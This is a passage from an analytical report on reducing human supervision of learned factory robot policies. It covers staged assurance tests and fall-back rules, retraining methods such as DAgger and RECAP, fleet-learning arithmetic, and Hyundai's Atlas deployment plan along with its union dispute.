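| 3. Sampled checks | A sensor checks every nut. A worker with other jobs nearby checks one in ten | 2,995 cycles without a failure, and 59 of 59 planted faults caught | Three failures in a shift: return to stage 2 |
| 4. Remote supervision | Nobody stands near the robot. A remote supervisor takes its calls and can send a worker | 6,294 more cycles with at most two failures, and successful handover drills | Three failures in a shift, or a call left unanswered for two minutes: return to stage 3 |
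| 5. Unattended work | Nobody is on call. The robot sets doubtful work aside or waits | 29,956 cycles without needing a person | Three failures in ten shifts: return to stage 4 |

Two rules apply at every stage. If a crooked nut gets past the sensor, the robot returns to stage 2, because the argument for fewer checks depended on the sensor catching crooked nuts. If anyone is hurt or a safety function fails, the robot stops until engineers have found the cause.

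Shadow running provides limited evidence about a robot arm because the arm doesn't carry out the movements the policy proposes. Engineers can see whether a proposed grasp is sensible, but not whether the grasp would slip or the nut would jam. The plan therefore includes practice on spare parts.

The fall-back rules must distinguish bad luck from a real decline. With a true success rate of 99.9%, the robot will have three or more failures in about one shift in 150. If its success rate drops to 99%, that will happen in 73% of shifts, so the factory will usually notice within a day or two. *ROBOGATE* instead proposes a warning when the success rate over the last 100 cycles falls by 5%, and a critical alarm at 10%. For a robot that starts at 99.9%, about five or six failures in 100 cycles would trigger the warning. A robot that had dropped to 99% would average one failure in 100 cycles, so it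 would almost never trigger the warning.

The manual samples at stage 3 are meant to catch faults that persist. If somebody knocks the sensor and every nut after that is crooked, a worker who checks one in ten will find out within ten cycles. The samples would hardly ever find a fault that occurs once in 20,000 nuts.

Stage 5 is the hardest stage to reach and the least valuable. A robot with a true success rate of 99.99% has only a 5% chance of passing the entry test, and it would need a rate of about 99.999% to have a 74% chance. The saving would be small because a robot at 99.9% needs a two-minute repair only about once every 2.6 shifts. If a worker costs $300 a shift, those repairs cost about 47 cents a shift in labor. Most factories could therefore stop at stage 4. Stage 5 would be worth the expense mainly where somebody would otherwise have to stay all night in an otherwise empty building.

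### Retesting after a change

An assurance case describes one version of the station, so the factory also needs rules for what happens when something changes:

| Change | Where the robot restarts | What the factory repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Stage 1 | The entry tests for stages 2 and 3, plus every failure seen so far |
| New gripper or camera | Stage 2 | 2,995 cycles, and a new alarm threshold for the failure detector |
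| New nut supplier or finish | Stage 2, for those nuts only | 2,995 cycles over at least 30 batches |
| Identical replacement part | Same stage | Manual checks of the next 299 nuts |
| New speed limit or safety setting | Out of production | The safety assessment, then the tests it affects |

A new policy version gets the strictest treatment because training can change how the robot handles every nut. Retesting the conditions that caused old failures takes relatively little work. If a reflection once caused a crooked nut, engineers can recreate the reflection and run the new version under it ten times. Agia describes a method called CUPID that traces a policy's failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most, which could help engineers decide what else to test.

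These rules also limit how often a factory can update its robots. A factory running three shifts a day, five days a week, can complete the 2,995 cycles in eight shifts, or less than three working days. Keeping a worker beside the robot for those shifts costs about $2,400, roughly 17% of what the robot in the earlier break-even example saves in a month before failures, so monthly updates would be affordable. But the 29,956 cycles for stage 5 take more than five weeks, so a robot updated monthly would never reach stage 5.

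A company with 20 identical stations could divide the 2,995 cycles among them and finish in less than half a shift. It would still pay for about eight shifts of checking, but the test would cover more cameras, grippers and batches. Because workers check every nut at this stage, a bad update wouldn't send more faulty cars to customers. But it could stop 20 lines at once, so the company should still try the update on one station first.

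### Paperwork and gamed numbers

Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

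Language models could make this problem worse by producing hundreds of pages of convincing safety cases in an afternoon. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites research on using GPT-4 to generate them.

A written assurance case is open to challenge only if somebody has the time and authority to challenge it. A factory could ask an engineer from another plant to look for a reason to refuse the next stage. It could also connect the claims to live data, so that a third failure in one shift automatically ends stage 3. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends recording near misses, unnecessary interventions and late handovers as well as accidents, which would reveal weak arguments before anyone gets hurt. If an assurance case has never delayed a release, managers should suspect that nobody is using it.

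Teams may also be tempted to game numerical thresholds. If a robot has to complete 299 cycles in a row, its team could restart the count after every failure. A robot with a true success rate of 98.5% would then appear to meet the 99% threshold after about 16 shifts on average. The team could also wait until after the test to introduce the shiny nuts, or leave retries out of its report. *HyperSim* (2026) reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three attempts.

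Figures can be misleading even when nobody is dishonest. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched a recording of every claimed success.

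A factory can prevent much of the manipulation of a robot's test results by writing down the start date, the number of cycles and the definition of a failure before the test. It should count every cycle that the robot starts, including any later called practice runs, and keep the video. The people who score the cycles shouldn't be the ones who trained the robot. The factory should also track the minutes that workers spend on the robot each shift and the number of defects, such as crooked nuts, that the next station finds. These figures are harder to manipulate because they come from outside the test. If the success rate rises and neither of them falls, the factory should check how the team is counting.

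## How fast will robots come to need less help?

A robot can move to a stage with less supervision only if its failure rate falls. Engineers can lower that rate with better sensors, fixtures and software. If the robot uses a learned policy, they can also retrain it on its failures and on the help people gave it. Edwards, whose company sells supervised parcel robots, writes that every intervention is training data. He expects the need for human help to shrink, but says it "never hits zero".

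### How a correction becomes training data

Suppose the packaging robot at Erlangen gets stuck on a cable hook again. A remote operator takes control of the arm, backs it away, frees the hook and pushes the cable down. The computer records the camera images and the operator's movements. Engineers add this recording to the earlier demonstrations, retrain the policy, and test the new version on snagged hooks and ordinary bags before installing it.

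This approach goes back to DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011 to fix a weakness in learning from demonstrations alone. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so a policy that makes one small error is soon in a situation they didn't cover, where it is likely to make another.

For example, a policy might make 100 decisions per cycle, with a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each. If every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, the policy averages about 0.5 wrong decisions per cycle. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, the average is 0.01. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong decisions without recovery, but only doubles it with recovery.

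DAgger teaches recovery in four steps:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The third step is hard for people, because few could look at a picture of a robot arm and give the exact movement it should have made. In 2019 Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which they tested on driving. A person watches the policy and takes over when it seems to be going wrong, and the system records the person's actions until they hand control back. Interventions by teleoperation in factories work the same way.

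But many factory interventions don't produce this kind of data. If a worker walks over and frees the cable by hand, the policy has no arm movement to copy. Corrections also tend to start late. At Erlangen, some failed insertions began with a poor grasp that looked harmless, and the policy can't learn to grasp the bag better from a recording that starts at the insertion.

### Learning from results

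A policy that only imitates can't do better than its demonstrations, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) points out. For example, people who steer a robot arm remotely often move it slowly, so the policy learns to move slowly too.

Reinforcement learning can raise that limit because the policy learns from the results of its own attempts. Google's QT-Opt, an early system, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts. One robot at the example station, which runs 379 cycles a shift, would need about 1,530 shifts to make that many.

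Later systems need much less practice, partly because people help. In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley presented HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot while it practises. They reported near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training on tasks such as assembling computer parts. On average, the robot succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. These laboratory results fall far short of proving that the system would be reliable in a factory, since even 100 successes in 100 attempts would support a success rate of only about 97%.

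Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, applied reinforcement learning to a much larger model. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes its method, RECAP, which combines demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. RECAP trains a second model, the value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. It then calculates the "advantage" of each action, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted.

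For example, the value function might estimate that the robot needs 40 more steps to finish a box. The robot pushes the cable for ten steps, and the estimate drops to 20. The total is now 30 steps instead of 40, so the push counts as a good action. If the estimate had risen to 45, the total would be 55, and the push would count as bad.

RECAP reduces each advantage to a label, good or bad, and trains the policy on the actions together with their labels. When the robot is working, the software sets the label to "good" so that the policy produces actions of that kind. Failed attempts remain useful because the policy learns from them what bad actions look like. If a worker had to free the cable by hand, the attempt can still count as a failure, and the value function may link that failure to the poor grasp.

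Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. It reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company measured these gains itself and has a commercial interest in them. The 2026 review cited above gives a larger gain for laundry, from 60% to over 90%. That figure is doubtful because the review describes RECAP as discarding failed attempts, which doesn't match the paper.

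Two studies from 2026, Zhai and colleagues' *HELP* and *Reverse to Advance*, dealt with the effort needed to collect corrections. Both concern robots that are still learning, so they provide little evidence of how often a trained robot would call for help on a production line.

### From 90% to 99.9%

Halving a robot's failure rate raises a 90% success rate to 95%. Going from 90% to 99% takes a little over three halvings, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same number again. Each halving takes longer than the last, because a better robot produces fewer failures to learn from.

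The table below assumes that engineers need 100 recorded failures for each round of training, and that each round halves the failure rate. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is probably optimistic. The table doesn't include the time spent on training and testing.

| Rounds of training | Success rate | Total cycles needed | One robot | 20 robots on the same job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | – | – |
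| 4 | 99.4% | 15,000 | 40 shifts | 2 shifts |
| 7 | 99.92% | 127,000 | 335 shifts | 17 shifts |
| 10 | 99.99% | 1,023,000 | 2,700 shifts | 135 shifts |

The last three rounds use 88% of the cycles. A single robot working three shifts a day, five days a week, would need about three and a half years to complete all ten rounds, while 20 robots would need nine weeks. This is the basic argument for fleet learning, where many robots pool their data and share one policy.

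How fast a robot improves depends more on how many different causes its failures have than on how many failures there are. Two robots might both succeed 99.9% of the time. One has ten possible causes of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 cycles. After 100,000 cycles, engineers have about ten examples of each cause and can probably fix most of them. The other robot has 1,000 possible causes, each occurring once in a million cycles. It also fails about 100 times in 100,000 cycles, but from about 95 different causes. Even if engineers could permanently fix each cause after seeing it once, the failure rate would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. Halving the rate would take about 693,000 cycles, or 1,830 shifts.

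Real robots are presumably somewhere between these two. A broadly trained model might learn from one snagged hook how to deal with several other kinds of snag, and would then improve faster than this suggests. But a new version can get worse at things the old one did well, so a factory has to retest it. The policy also can't learn from silent failures until somebody finds them.

But engineers can stage rare failures instead of waiting for them, or remove their causes. A feeder that presents every nut at the same angle, for example, prevents a class of bad grasps without any training. At Longcheer's tablet factory, the team fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors and lost commands, so better training was only part of the improvement there.

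There is very little factory data on how fast failure rates fall. Xiaomi's reported success rate at its nut station rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, so the failure rate halved about every seven or eight weeks. If that continued, the robot would reach 99.9% around March 2027. It would be a mistake to plan a factory around this extrapolation, because it relies on two company figures, one of them from a test of unknown length, and early problems are usually the easiest to fix.

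### Hyundai's plan for Atlas

Most builders and buyers of humanoid robots expect their use to spread as fleets learn. The most detailed published timetable is from Hyundai Motor Group (2026), which plans to train Boston Dynamics' Atlas at a centre in Georgia, use it in its nearby car plant, and feed data from the plant back into training. The company would add tasks one at a time, after checking each process for safety and quality.

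| When | Hyundai's plan | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Train Atlas at the new centre | Practice in a copy of the factory, where mistakes don't reach customers |
| 2028 | Put parts in order for assembly | The right part in the right slot, at the line's pace, with protection if the robot falls |
| 2030 | Assemble components | Joints that hold, with an independent check wherever a bad one could cause a recall |
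| Later | Heavy, repetitive and complex work across whole sites | Low failure rates on many tasks at once, and enough people to answer the calls |

The last column is an inference from the earlier calculations, since Hyundai hasn't published a required success rate for any stage.

The plan is on schedule so far. The centre began pilot operations in June and full operation in September (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Atlas is learning there to prepare materials and sort parts into assembly order. Hyundai intends to deploy about 25,000 of the robots over the next few years and to expand the centre to about ten times its size. It also plans a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year, which would be enough to make the 25,000 in ten months.

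The strongest argument for humanoids is that factories can reuse both their existing workspaces and the robots themselves. Humanoids can use aisles, racks and workstations built for people, which avoids expensive rebuilding. When the product changes, the factory can retrain the robots instead of scrapping them. If thousands of robots share their experience, a fault in one can help improve all the others. Producing robots in large numbers also lowers their price. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that by 2035 an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 to buy and about $2 an hour to run.

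Hyundai has a financial interest in Atlas because it owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics lost 626.6 billion won in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of 136 billion won, and that it may sell shares to the public around 2029 or 2030. A plan for 25,000 robots helps to attract investors. Roland Berger, a consultancy, also has an interest in the market's growth, because it advises companies that are thinking of entering it.

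Customers outside the Hyundai group will provide better evidence. Boston Dynamics (2026) committed all of that year's Atlas robots to Hyundai's centre and its AI partner, Google DeepMind. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas in early 2027.

### The case for purpose-built machines

Sceptics think a factory with one job to do should buy a machine designed for that job. Edwards objects that humanoids are too expensive and that specialised parcel sorters are faster, though he doesn't dispute that the AI is good enough for many tasks. He expects humanoids to become competitive once companies can make them cheaply in large numbers, and he thinks Tesla will do this first because it has already learned to mass-produce cars.

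The calculation with 1,000 rare causes supports a stronger version of the sceptics' argument, which is that purpose-built machines remove the variation a learned policy has to cope with. A bowl feeder lines up every nut, a fixture holds every part, and a guard keeps stray objects out, so there are far fewer ways for a cycle to go wrong. A humanoid adds new ways to fail, such as losing its balance or wearing out a finger. Roland Berger is optimistic about the market, but it reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume production. It also reports that the cost of critical parts, such as actuators (the motor units in the joints), has to fall by 50% to 90%.

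But this argument is about the robot's body as well as its AI. A fixed arm can also run a learned policy, as at Erlangen, and get much of the flexibility without legs, so factories may well use many learned policies but few humanoids.

### Task by task

Candelon and Asséo expect neither side to win everywhere. They write that robots already do cleaning and inspection at scale. They estimate that handling parts on assembly lines will follow within three years, restocking shelves within five, and general help at home within 10 to 15. Candelon is a partner at a private equity firm, and Asséo helps sell AGIBOT's robots in Europe, so both could gain from fast adoption.

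They illustrate the unevenness with a race in Beijing in August. The winning humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with 21.5 seconds for the previous year's winner, but it couldn't stop and crashed into a padded barrier. They expect robots' hands to improve as quickly as their legs have. That may be too hopeful, because a robot can win a sprint with one good run but has to work reliably every time on a production line.

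GlobalFoundries is a more useful comparison because it is buying two kinds of robot from the same maker. It has used Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, for inspections in Vermont for more than four years. In Singapore, two Spots have made more than 90,000 inspections since April with a 99% mission success rate, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). The 99% is a company figure for missions, each of which may include many inspections. The two companies still have to identify suitable jobs for Atlas. This difference between the robots fits the task-by-task view well, since a robot that only looks at equipment can usually try again the next day if it misses a reading.

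### What workers have asked for

Hyundai's South Korean union responded to the Atlas plan within weeks, declaring that "not a single robot can enter the production floor" without an agreement (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). The union, which defends its members' jobs and pay, argued that Hyundai wants to save on labor. It said three workers who cover a station around the clock cost 300 million won a year (about $204,000), while a robot needs only maintenance once the company has bought it. The union also objected to Hyundai moving production from South Korea to Georgia, where Atlas will start.

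Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that by June the union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protections. It later struck for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns to Kia* cites industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles in lost production and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. The lost sales would cover the price of about 11,500 Atlas robots, at the market's estimate of 200 million won each. But the dispute was also about pay and bonuses, so robots account for only part of the loss.

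The two sides reached a deal on 25 August, and 61.5% of the members who voted approved it. On robots, it contains three main commitments:

- Hyundai will share its progress on new businesses and technologies with the union, and the two will respond to the changes together.
- Hyundai will hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.
- The two sides will hold further talks about employment when new businesses start, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

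The reported terms don't include the veto that the union demanded in January. Both sides also agreed that physical AI and robotics are essential to Hyundai's future. The union gained information and a place in the discussions, but how much these matter depends on how early the company shares its plans.

The 500 new jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, presents them as a way to ease fears of job losses. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, adds as background that Hyundai is about to rebuild some of its Korean lines and move many workers. The same article reports that Kia, Hyundai's sister company, and its union promised in a separate agreement to work towards job security as the industry changes, but did not guarantee a number of jobs.

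Unions elsewhere have put up less resistance. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics says that Germany's strong unions understand the benefits of the robots and support them (Chea, 2026, *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant*). Her organisation represents the robot industry, and German unions might describe their position differently.

Hyundai says people will train and oversee the robots while the robots do the heavy or dangerous work. The number of people needed depends on how reliable the robots are. If all 25,000 robots worked at once, each shift would need about 4,200 supervisors at one person for every six robots, or 500 at one for every 50. The reported terms of the August deal don't set a ratio. They also don't settle who gets the supervising jobs, what those jobs pay, or whether workers can refuse to let their corrections train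 a robot that may replace them.

### Where the forecasts differ

The main disagreement about how fast reliability will grow is probably over how well training can keep removing failures, rather than the amount of data. If 25,000 robots did the same 76-second job, they would complete the million cycles in the table in under an hour. With 25 robots on each of 1,000 different jobs, it would take about seven weeks to complete a million cycles of every job. Optimists assume that each round of training will keep removing a large share of the remaining failures, while sceptics assume that those failures have too many causes. A maker could test this by publishing monthly counts of cycles, failures and distinct causes of failure for one station.

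The value of a robot's flexibility depends on how often the work changes. Suppose a single-purpose machine costs $200,000 and needs an $80,000 rebuild for each new product, while a humanoid costs $300,000 and needs $20,000 of retraining and testing. If both work equally fast, the humanoid becomes cheaper at the second product change. A tablet factory might reach its second change in two years, but a car plant that keeps a model for six years might wear out the robot before then. Hyundai claims that most tasks take less than a day to teach. Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time takes at least eight shifts at the example station, so testing would take longer than teaching.

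The cost of supervision can decide whether the robot pays for itself at all. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports the maker's claim that most customers will recover their money within two years. On the union's figures, an Atlas that cost 200 million won and fully replaced three workers would pay for itself in eight months. If it were half as productive as a person, and each shift had one supervisor for every six robots, it would save 150 million won a year but cost 50 million in supervision, so the payback would take two years, not counting maintenance. At 30% of a person's productivity, with the same supervision, it would take five years.

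The same problem affects Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour. A supervisor who costs $300 a shift adds $6.25 an hour to the cost of each of six robots, or $0.75 to each of 50. Supervision is a larger share of the total cost when the robots are cheap, so a company that buys them for their low price has even more reason to care how often they need help.

Standards could delay the humanoids even if they become reliable enough. Roland Berger expects ratification, adoption and certification to take at least two to three years. ISO's first humanoid standard isn't due until 2028, the year Hyundai plans to start using humanoids. Hyundai could still have them sort parts behind a barrier that year, but assembly in 2030 will be harder to fence off if people are working on the same cars. The existing robot standard covers purpose-built arms in fixed cells, so they don't face this delay.
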